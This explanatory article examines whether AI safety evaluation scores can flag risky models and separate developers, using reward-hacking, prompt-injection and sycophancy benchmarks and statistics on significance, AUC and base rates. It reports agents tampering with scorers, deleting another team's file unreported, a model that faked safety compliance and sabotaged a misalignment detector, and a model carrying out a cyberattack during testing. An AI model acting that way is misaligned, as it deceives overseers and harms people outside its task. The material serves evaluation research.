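# Can AI evaluation scores identify risky models across developers?

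## What does it mean to flag a risky model by its score?

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks or prompts, grade what it does, and sum up the grades in a number, the evaluation score. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before release, and outside organisations publish tables that let buyers and governments compare models from different companies. Some of the tests concern safety, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon or whether it cheats at its work. Flagging a model as risky because of its score means predicting, from what it did in a test, that it will do harm or help people do harm once it is in use.

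A recent case is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan opened on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks (standard tests given to models under the same conditions) and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The benchmark on reward hacking got the most press attention. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses that term for an AI's pursuit of a strategy that scores well but that its designers neither expected nor wanted. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which an agent, a model that works through a task on its own, cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to iAfrica. The two highest rates were 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 50.9%, for xAI's Grok 4.7.

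These rates are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It lists three kinds of conduct that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

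The average score supports weaker conclusions about harm in use than some newspapers drew. It covers 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, presumably with room to cheat in each, since a scenario without shortcuts could not measure cheating. Nobody knows how often an office or a software team puts an agent in situations like these. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* nevertheless told readers that the two worst models resort to unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks. Models with the same average can also cheat in different patterns. A model that always cheated in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine would score 64%, and so would a model that cheated in 64% of the runs of every scenario. A buyer whose work resembled the nine clean scenarios would have little to fear from the first model but much to fear from the second.

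Some evidence suggests that a model's rate of cheating on tests could indicate more serious misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began pretending to follow safety rules. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Standard corrective training made it behave well in chat but left it misaligned in programming. However, Anthropic had set this model up to learn cheating, so the result is no reason to think that a product with a 4.1% cheating rate is more dangerous than one with a 0.8% rate.

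The order of the developers also depends on the test. On reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. On indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers got through within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, respectively. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A reader who wanted one list of risky developers would first have to decide which test matters more, and that can't be determined from the tracker.

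Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's clients, and reports that its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The ties don't obviously explain the ranking, since xAI and Google are also clients and their models have the two worst reward-hacking scores. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks.

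### From prompts to a decision

Flagging a model by its score means deciding to treat it as risky because the score falls on the unacceptable side of a threshold. That decision depends on which prompts testers choose, how a person or program grades the model's responses, which formula turns the grades into a score, and where the threshold is set. Somebody then acts on the flag, perhaps by delaying the model's release or buying another product.

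Cheating is harder to grade than it sounds. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried three methods in *EvilGenie*, a reward-hacking benchmark for programming: extra unit tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. They checked the methods against human review and one another. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. In ambiguous cases, however, a stricter judge and a more lenient one would give the same agent different scores.

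Whether a model is flagged also depends on how its score is calculated. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that in an earlier Gray Swan comparison, attackers had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance across 15. With a threshold of 1%, the same model facing the same attacks would be flagged on the 15-attempt score but not on the single-attempt score.

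SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how the networking company tested 15 proprietary models from five vendors. Cisco's researchers sent 30,090 single hostile prompts and held 1,456 conversations in which the attacker adapted over several turns. For each type of test, they measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Cisco proposed that people review a model by hand before deployment if its two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. It also proposed that a provider hold a release if the model does more than three points worse than before on the most successful kinds of attack. Eight of the 15 models exceeded the 15-point threshold. The table applies that rule to five of them.

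| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Gap in points | Manual review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 22.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 12.6 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 55.2 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 54.2 | Yes |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 34.0 | Yes |

Nova Micro, an Amazon model, looks like the worst of the five on single prompts but ranks in the middle once attackers can adapt. Cisco's rule flags models on which the two tests disagree, so a model that gave way to 60% of the attacks in each test would escape review. Cisco may have good reasons to look at disagreement, which does show that the single-prompt score is misleading, but a flag doesn't mean that a model is easy to attack.

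Flags can also lead to milder steps than rejection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, which pairs tests with targeted further training so that a developer can find a weakness, train against it and measure the effect. A false alarm that leads to some extra training does less harm than one that keeps a product off the market, and laws and company policies set, or should set, their thresholds with that harm in mind.

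### Criterion and validity

A claim that a score predicts risk has to specify the criterion, which is the later or outside outcome being predicted, such as the rate at which a model misbehaves after release. Predictive validity is how well a score obtained now predicts a criterion measured later. A table of scores alone, however careful, contains no evidence of predictive validity because it doesn't include the criterion. Even with data on the criterion, the accuracy of a flag would depend on the base rate, which is the share of all models that are risky, and on how reliably the score ranks risky models above safe ones, which is measured by a statistic called the AUC.

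Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a way for a regulator to get part of the evidence before release. The developer submits its evaluation results. The regulator then builds a second set of tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer without letting it run them. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each test, and the regulator checks the predictions against what the model does. A developer who does little better than 50% evidently doesn't understand how its own results carry over to new conditions, and the regulator could ask for more tests or closer monitoring, or block the release. Chan infers that someone who can't predict another test probably can't predict the real world either. That seems right, but the regulator is still only checking predictions about tests, and a developer might make those very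 well and still be wrong about how the model will behave with customers.

Construct validity is whether a score measures the property that its makers claim it measures. Gray Swan and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety each have a benchmark that they say measures cheating. For the Center's benchmark, CheatBench, researchers wrote tasks in ten categories and hid in each a file with a ready-made answer, without expressly forbidding the models to use it, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. OpenAI's Astra had the lowest cheating rate in that round, 48.2% of trials, while Grok 4.6 cheated in 81.5%. In a later round, reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%.

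Grok and Gemini models do badly on both benchmarks, and Opus 5.5 does well on both. But one version of Astra scored 48.2% and a later one scored 0.8%, which is hard to explain if the benchmarks measure the same trait, unless OpenAI changed the model a great deal in between. More likely, the benchmarks count different things as cheating. An agent that opens a file nobody told it to leave alone is arguably being resourceful, but it is much harder to say that of an agent that tampers with its own scorer. "Cheating" covers both, so a buyer needs to know which one the score refers to.

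Many disputes over what a score measures are about whether it measures capability, which is what a model can do when pushed to do its best, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when people use it. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) makes this distinction for dangerous knowledge. Older tests such as WMDP measure how much a model knows that could help someone make a weapon. Fortress measures willingness to help, using more than 1,010 hostile prompts, each paired with a harmless one to catch models that refuse everything. A model may refuse to share dangerous knowledge it has, or comply without knowing anything useful. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rate measures propensity, which changes with the set-up. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that an instruction as plain as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the cheating.

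### Three meanings of "risky"

People call a model risky because it often misbehaves in ordinary use, could enable severe misuse, or has already caused harm. A model can be risky in one of these senses but not in another.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already caused harm when it passed a basic test of its safeguards against misuse. The nonprofit FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. It ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, the first found at a cost of about $58, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. About a week before those results came out, OpenAI had disclosed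 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a hacking challenge in a pre-release test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). FAR.AI had tested how well the models resist people who try to misuse them, and the cyberattack did not involve anyone trying to do that.

A model can also misbehave often but resist misuse. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks and in 100% of tasks requiring complex reports or factual answers. The previous version, Fable 5, gave FAR.AI no help when it tested for misuse. The results come from different versions, so the comparison is a little loose, but the combination makes sense because copying from an answer file and explaining how to make a nerve agent are different failings, and a developer can train against one and neglect the other.

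GPT-6.2 Astra shows the reverse pattern, more faintly. It had the lowest reward-hacking rate on Gray Swan's list, yet a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons still succeeded against it 2.9% of the time. That is low compared with other models, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent of one another (they probably aren't), two dozen would give even odds of at least one success. Whether a successful jailbreak would yield real help depends on the model's capability, which neither rate measures. Good behavior under normal conditions is also a poor guide to behavior under attack. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that when the industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 text models, 35 got a lower safety grade once the testers used jailbreaks.

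### Responses, models and developers

A score can support a conclusion about a single response, a model, or the company that made the model. An engineer reading an agent's log wants to know whether a particular deletion was cheating, and the model's average cheating rate hardly helps with that.

A buyer choosing a model needs a conclusion about that model in the configuration it will run in. Kolter's example is a firm that hosts an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and wants to know whether it behaves reasonably by default. The developer's name is a weak guide to this. Google's models on the reward-hacking list include Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Even the model's name may not be specific enough. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help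 Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed this kind of difference.

A company that standardises on one supplier will use models that don't exist yet, so it needs to know whether a developer's next release will resemble the last few. Two developers hold the seven top places, which is some evidence that something in how they train or test models carries over from one to the next. But the rates don't separate developers cleanly. Gray Swan's announcement gives rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate falls inside that range.

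A regulator choosing whom to inspect also needs to judge developers' practices as much as their products. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized the lack of an independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. A public tracker only partly solves this problem, because a company may get a good score through careful work or by training on situations that resemble the test. An inspector could at least ask about things that aren't in a table of scores, such as how long outside testers had with a model before its release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days instead of weeks.

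## How can developers differ significantly while single models stay hard to tell apart?

Suppose testers give the same prompts to models from two developers and find that one developer's models misbehave more on average. A tiny p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but it is almost no help in judging how much a single response, or a single model's score, reveals about which developer it came from.

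The p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the two developers did not really differ. It depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores, and on how many scores there are. The effect size d captures the relative gap. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their own group's average. With n independent scores from each developer, the test statistic is roughly

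z = d × √(n/2)

and a larger z means a smaller p-value. Take d = 0.2, which statisticians conventionally call small. Fifty scores per developer give z = 1.0 and p = 0.32, which nobody would report as a finding. Two hundred give z = 2.0 and p = 0.046, and eight hundred give z = 4.0 and p = 0.00006. The models behave in exactly the same way in all three cases. Testers with more scores know the two averages more precisely, but the scores around those averages are as scattered as ever.

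The AUC measures how far the two sets of scores overlap. Here it is the probability that a random score from the worse-scoring developer exceeds a random score from the other one. At 0.5 the scores give no clue to the developer, and at 1 the two sets do not overlap at all. If both sets follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, d alone determines the AUC. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between two randomly drawn scores is itself normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

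AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The number of scores does not appear in the formula. An effect of d = 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56 with fifty scores or fifty thousand, and an AUC of 0.9 would take a d of about 1.8. An AUC of this kind describes how well scores separate developers. To learn how well they separate risky models from safe ones, testers would also need a criterion.

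### Six developers on eighteen scales

The fullest comparison of this sort is a preprint, *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026), which tested 18 models from six developers on 18 behavioural scales. Fourteen of the scales measure a definite failing, such as overconfidence, false balance (giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favours one) or one of several kinds of sycophancy (undue deference to the user). The other four measure leanings on subjects such as economic inequality, where no position counts as correct.

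Each test item is a passage of two to four sentences with blanks to fill. One blank measures the behaviour, and its five options run from 1 to 5 on the scale. Three decoy blanks on unrelated matters are meant to hide the item's purpose. The format is forced-choice, so the model must pick from the options given. Language models wrote the items, and other language models judged their quality. Each tested model whose responses came back complete answered between 118 and 258 items per scale.

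Bosnjakovic pooled all the responses from each developer's models and compared the developers two at a time with a rank-based test. Each pooled group has several hundred responses, and Bosnjakovic points out that at that size a difference of a tenth of a point on the five-point scale is enough for statistical significance. A difference therefore counted only if it had a p-value below 0.05 after Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter when there are many pairs to compare, and an effect size of at least 0.2. Of 230 comparisons, 79 met both criteria, and these came from 15 of the 18 scales. On one of the other three, which measures whether a model sacrifices truth to calm a conflict, five developers all averaged between 2.22 and 2.29.

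The second criterion is sensible but not demanding. An effect of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, so two developers can meet the criterion even when their individual responses are nearly indistinguishable.

A side experiment in the same study shows how sample size affects significance. Bosnjakovic gave the models two versions of the false-balance scale, one with decoys and one without. Removing the decoys raised the number of significant differences between pairs of models from 8 to 18, and the overall test statistic from 27.7 to 45.7. This increase isn't evidence that decoys mask real differences, because the version without decoys had 174 items and the other had 101, and the extra items alone would have raised the statistic to about 47.7. The models were, if anything, slightly less distinct without decoys, even though ten more pairs differed significantly.

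The contrast between Mistral and Anthropic shows what a convincing p-value can mean for single responses. On authority-weighted sycophancy, Mistral's models averaged 1.94 and Anthropic's 1.59. The corrected p-value is below 0.0001 and d is 0.479. Bosnjakovic also gives the rank-biserial correlation, 0.245. To obtain it, one compares every Mistral response with every Anthropic response, takes the share of pairs in which Mistral's is the more deferential, and subtracts the share in which Anthropic's is. The AUC is the first share plus half of the ties, and so

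rank-biserial correlation = 2 × AUC − 1

A correlation of 0.245 therefore means an AUC of about 0.62. The formula that assumes normally distributed scores gives 0.63, which is close given that the actual scores are whole numbers bunched near the bottom of a five-point scale. Someone who saw one response from each developer, and had only the scores to go by, would correctly pick out Mistral's about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

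Even the largest effect in the study leaves a good deal of overlap between developers. Meta and OpenAI differ by d = 0.765 on a scale named LLM Consciousness Defensiveness, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.349, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.67. These figures may slightly understate the separation because they compare responses across different items, and some items presumably draw more deference than others from every model. Comparing responses to the same item would remove that variation.

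### From single responses to whole models

A buyer who chooses a model will get thousands of responses from it. The average of those responses can be a good guide to the model even if each one is a poor guide, because the variation between responses largely cancels out. An AUC of 0.62 for single responses therefore doesn't determine whether models are easy to tell apart.

Bosnjakovic publishes average scores for three Anthropic and three Meta models on four scales, where lower scores are better. Pairing each Anthropic model with each Meta model gives nine comparisons, and we can count how often the Meta model did worse.

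| Scale | Anthropic's models | Meta's models | Meta's model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| False balance | 1.40, 1.41, 1.45 | 1.34, 1.44, 2.23 | 5 of 9 pairings |
| Authority-weighted sycophancy | 1.51, 1.54, 1.73 | 1.69, 1.89, 2.25 | 8 of 9 |
| Epistemic sycophancy | 1.32, 1.36, 1.39 | 1.48, 1.51, 1.99 | 9 of 9 |
| Consciousness defensiveness | 1.29, 1.40, 1.46 | 1.60, 1.68, 2.79 | 9 of 9 |

On false balance, the developer's name is almost useless for picking the better of two models, because it is right in only five of nine pairings, an AUC of 0.56. On epistemic sycophancy, it is right in every pairing in this small set. Authority-weighted sycophancy most clearly shows the difference between comparing models and comparing single responses. The effect size between Meta and Anthropic is 0.410, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 for single responses, yet Meta's model is worse in eight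 of nine pairings.

A perfect count can still depend on small margins. On epistemic sycophancy, Meta's best model and Anthropic's worst are 0.09 points apart on a five-point scale. Bosnjakovic ran each scale only once per model, so nobody knows how much the averages would change on a second run. A new set of 170 items might well reverse the order of those two models.

Meta's results also depend heavily on one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest score in every row of the table. On false balance, where lower scores are better, it scored 2.23. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.34, better than all three Anthropic models, but Meta's average was still the worst of any developer. Without Llama 3.1 8B, Bosnjakovic reports, Meta would move from fifth place to third on both false balance and emotional sycophancy but stay last on moral sycophancy, consciousness defensiveness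 and emotional calibration.

Bosnjakovic keeps the small model in Meta's average because companies do use cheap models of this kind for routine traffic. That is reasonable if the average is supposed to describe what a customer of Meta's whole range would encounter, but it doesn't justify judging Llama 3.3 70B by that average. On most scales, models from one developer differ from each other about as much as the developers' averages do. The choice of models also affects comparisons between other developers, since most of Google's entries were from its faster and cheaper Flash tier, while Anthropic's included a flagship.

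### Hundreds of responses, three models

Responses from one model resemble each other more than they resemble responses from another model. If Llama 3.1 8B gives undue deference on one item, it will probably do so on many others, so the hundredth such response adds little to what a tester already knows about Meta. Counting hundreds of these responses as independent observations makes the p-value too small. Bosnjakovic concedes that the pooled p-values are optimistic for this reason, and gives this as the main reason for relying on effect sizes.

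Statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of responses per model. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between models of the same developer. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be worth as much. Suppose that a developer has three models, each of which answers 175 items, and that the ICC is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 174 × 0.05 = 9.7, and the 525 responses are worth about 54. Adding items hardly helps. With three models and this ICC, a million items per model would still be worth only 60 independent responses.

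If both sides of the comparison between Mistral and Anthropic had this structure, z would fall from about 7.8 to 2.5. The estimate would still rest on only six models, and a test that accounts for that small number gives a p-value of about 0.07, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The ICC of 0.05 is illustrative. A rough calculation from the published averages on authority-weighted sycophancy suggests an ICC near 0.02 for Anthropic, whose models score similarly, and near 0.1 for Meta.

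The ICC also determines how well whole models can be told apart. A model's average over m responses has less random scatter than a single response, so the effect size for averages is d × √(m / design effect). The table uses this formula with d = 0.479 and, again, 175 responses from each of three models. It assumes scores are normally distributed, and the AUC for single responses is 0.63 in every row.

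| ICC | Design effect | Worth of 525 responses | AUC for whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 192 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 54 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 35.8 | 15 | 0.77 |

With an ICC of 0.01, a developer's models are nearly identical, and any one of them is enough to identify the developer. With an ICC of 0.20, they vary so much that a buyer who relied on the developer's name would be wrong in almost a quarter of pairings. Most readers would be satisfied with a report that gives only the p-value and the AUC for responses, but they couldn't use it to tell which situation applies.

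A cautious analyst might test one average per model instead of the individual responses. With three models from each of two developers, the six models can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the developers did not differ, each split would be equally likely, and only two of them put all of one developer's models above all of the other's. An exact two-sided rank test therefore cannot produce a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. Anthropic and Meta reach that limit on epistemic sycophancy, where all nine pairings of an Anthropic model with a Meta model favor the same developer, but the result still isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. Four models from each developer could lower the p-value to 0.03. For any result to remain significant after Holm's correction across all 15 pairs of six developers, at least one pair would need about six models on each side, with no overlap between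 the two developers' averages.

So the same study can produce a p-value below 0.0001 for a contrast that barely shows in single responses, and a p-value of 0.10 for models that a buyer could sort without error. Whether to treat items or models as the sample depends on the claim. Somebody who only wants to know whether these particular Mistral models are more deferential than these particular Anthropic models on similar items can reasonably treat the items as the sample. A claim about how Mistral makes models, or about what its next one will be like, needs a sample of models. Bosnjakovic makes this distinction and limits the conclusions to items of the same type, without extending them to unseen models.

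The study's central result should be read the same way. Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that appear on all the scales (xAI does not) from best to worst on each of the 14 failings, and measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.527 (p = 0.000006). Anthropic was first or second on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta was last on ten. The rankings on three scales of political and social leaning showed no significant agreement (W = 0.289, p = 0.48).

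A W of 0.527 across 14 rankings means that pairs of rankings correlate at about 0.49 on average. The rankings do agree, but with many exceptions. For instance, OpenAI was best on overconfidence and worst on treating humans as instruments. The p-value is harder to accept because it treats the 14 scales as independent, yet five of them measure some form of sycophancy. False balance also appears twice, once with its scale reversed, although counting it once only lowers W to 0.51. A bigger problem is that mostly the same models answered all the scales, so a single weak model like Llama 3.1 8B can repeatedly push its developer towards last place. The agreement is good evidence that the groups of models tested differ in a general way, but much weaker evidence about the developers themselves.

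Bosnjakovic compared model generations across four major version changes, such as GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The newer model did better on 26 of 30 scale comparisons, for which Bosnjakovic reports a p-value of 0.00003. But the comparisons come from only four pairs of models, so they are not 30 independent results. All four pairs favored the newer model, which would happen one time in sixteen if each pair were equally likely to favor either model. The trend may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

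### Odds ratios and significant variables

Medical statisticians have long known that a marker can differ significantly between two groups and still be poor at identifying which group an individual belongs to. They often describe the link between a marker and a disease with an odds ratio, the odds of a positive marker among people who have the disease divided by the odds among people who don't. Epidemiologists regard an odds ratio of 3 as strong. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) works out what that means for individual patients. A yes-or-no marker with an odds ratio of 3 that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people will find only about 25% of the sick. A marker with the same odds ratio that finds 80% of the sick will wrongly flag almost 60% of the healthy.

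Pepe and colleagues express the odds ratio for continuous markers per two standard deviations and conclude that a marker with a ratio below about 16 classifies people very inaccurately. At 16, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people still misses more than 40% of sick people. On this scale, the odds ratio between Mistral and Anthropic is about 2.6. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives similar results for genetic variants. A variant with an odds ratio of 1.5 that identified 80% of cases would also mislabel about 73% of healthy people, and at an odds ratio of 10 it would still mislabel 29%.

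A second marker can also be statistically significant yet add little to the first. Pepe and colleagues studied two blood markers for pancreatic cancer. After adjustment for the first, the second had an odds ratio of 2.54 and a p-value of 0.002, so it carried some information of its own. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first marker alone detected 68% of cancers, and the two together detected 71%. Similarly, an evaluator who adds the developer's name to a model's own score could find that the name is highly significant but hardly improves decisions.

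Genetic studies had found many significant variants that did little to improve disease prediction. In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) explain that significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the underlying distributions, so variables that predict very well may also fail to look significant. Their alternative method of choosing variables cut the error rate on a well-known set of breast cancer data from 30% to 8%. That is limited evidence from one data set, but their general point doesn't depend on it. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* reports that, in biomedical data on pain, regressions with non-significant coefficients often predicted moderately well.

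There are few AI models to compare, so even a safety test that perfectly separated risky models from safe ones could fail to reach p = 0.05 in a study with three of each. Evaluators who discarded every test that missed that threshold when each model counted as one data point might throw out a good one.

### From the group to the individual

Forensic psychologists have disputed whether risk estimates for groups can be applied to individuals, whose liberty may depend on the answer. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts violent offenders into nine categories by score. Its developers followed more than 600 offenders to see who would be violent again, and in the fifth category 41 of 116 were, or 35%. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued that such instruments, built from groups, estimate an individual's risk with hardly any precision. They gave a 95% confidence interval of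 27% to 44% for the fifth category as a group. When they put a sample size of one into the same formula, the interval for any single member was 3% to 91%, so wide that they called the results virtually meaningless for individuals.

The second interval is a mistake. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, soon objected that the 35% comes from a sample of many people, so it is meaningless to enter one as the sample size in the formula. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, criticized the calculation in detail. For a category in which 13% reoffended, a sample of one would have to contain 0.13 of a reoffender. The formula is also an approximation that breaks down in very small samples. Above all, an interval calculated from a group's outcomes is an interval for the group's risk, and changing the sample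 size can't make it an interval for Mr Jones's own risk.

Imrey and Dawid compare two hypothetical categories of people. In the first, everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the second, 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If researchers draw two people from either category and observe each of them once, they will see two reoffenders with probability 0.36, one with probability 0.48 and none with probability 0.16. The probabilities would also match between the categories for a sample of any other size. One outcome per person therefore can't show how risk varies within a category. Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly, because those in the second category would do the same thing every time.

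Hart, Michie and Cooke were still right that small samples give wide intervals for groups. A later study by Hart and Cooke included 90 offenders, of whom 16 reoffended, and its margins were large. Imrey and Dawid accept that nobody should rely on an instrument built from so few cases, but add that more data would narrow the margins. Hart, Michie and Cooke were also right that a group's average need not be the risk of any member, and that a known risk can leave the outcome uncertain. Even if a court knew that a man's risk of reoffending was exactly 50%, it would not know whether he would reoffend. Outcomes are predictable only if most people's risks are close to 0 or 1 and the instrument distinguishes the high risks from the low ones.

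The estimates can still be useful. Mossman and Sellke argue that someone who has to make a decision does better with a well-founded probability than without one, even though some decisions will turn out wrong. If a person's category is all that anyone knows about them, it is rational to act on the category's rate. By that reasoning, a buyer who knew only the developer's name could use the developer's average. But buyers of AI models are usually not in that position, because they can test the model.

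Evaluators can measure an individual model's behaviour more precisely than anyone can measure an individual offender's, because they can run the same model a hundred thousand times under the same conditions. An offender can't be released repeatedly under identical conditions to have his crimes counted. If a model cheated in 13% of those runs, and the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 12.8% to 13.2%. This would be a valid interval for that model's own rate because all the data would come from that model.

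Repeated testing can make single models easier to tell apart. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. A model's repeated answers were so alike that the researchers could identify it from its pattern of answers and non-answers. Models from the same developer were less consistently alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differed clearly, and Flash failed to give a valid answer to 17% of the items, compared with 2% for Flash-Lite. These questionnaires measure personality and moral attitudes, which are far removed from misconduct, and recognising a model from its answers does not necessarily make its behaviour easy to predict.

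The figure of a hundred thousand runs also assumes that the runs are independent, a condition testers rarely meet. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, much as responses from the same model do. If a tester runs each of 25 scenarios five times, and the ICC within scenarios is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 125 runs give only as much information as about 42 independent ones. More repeats of the same scenarios would never raise that number above 50. The tester would have to write new scenarios to learn more about how a model behaves in general.

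## How accurate is a flag, and how does the base rate change it?

Testers who flag models by their scores can mistakenly flag a safe model or clear a risky one. To count these mistakes, they need criterion data that show which models were actually risky. Suppose they have such data for 100 models, 5 of which were risky.

| | Risky | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Cleared | 1 | 76 | 77 |
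| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table, and machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix. Its columns give the sensitivity, which is the share of risky models that the testers flagged (4 of 5, or 80%), and the specificity, which is the share of safe models that they cleared (76 of 95, or 80%). Its rows give the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged models that are risky (4 of 23, or 17%), and the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared models that are safe (76 of 77, or 99%).

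If 5 of 100 models are risky and a test is right 80% of the time for risky and safe models alike, it will flag 4 risky models and 19 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 17% chance of being risky (4 of 23), not the 80% a buyer might assume from the test's accuracy. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away 19 safe models to avoid 4 risky ones.

A flagged model is still more than three times as likely to be risky as a model picked at random. An exact test on this table gives p = 0.01, so a researcher could truthfully report a significant link between flags and risk. Among cleared models, 99% are safe, but that is only four percentage points above the 95% for all the models.

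Now suppose 30 of the 100 models are risky and the test is as good as before. The testers flag 24 of the 30 risky models and 14 of the 70 safe ones. Of the 38 flagged models, 24 (63%) are risky. The negative predictive value falls to 90% (56 of the 62 unflagged models are safe).

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a model is risky divided by the probability that it is safe:

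odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction on the right is the positive likelihood ratio, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in both examples. With 5 risky models in 100, a flag raises the odds that a model is risky from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of 17%. With 30, it raises them from 30:70 to 120:70, or 63%. A flag from this test is more likely right than wrong only if more than 20% of models are risky. If only 5% are risky, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 19, which at the same sensitivity requires a specificity above about 96%.

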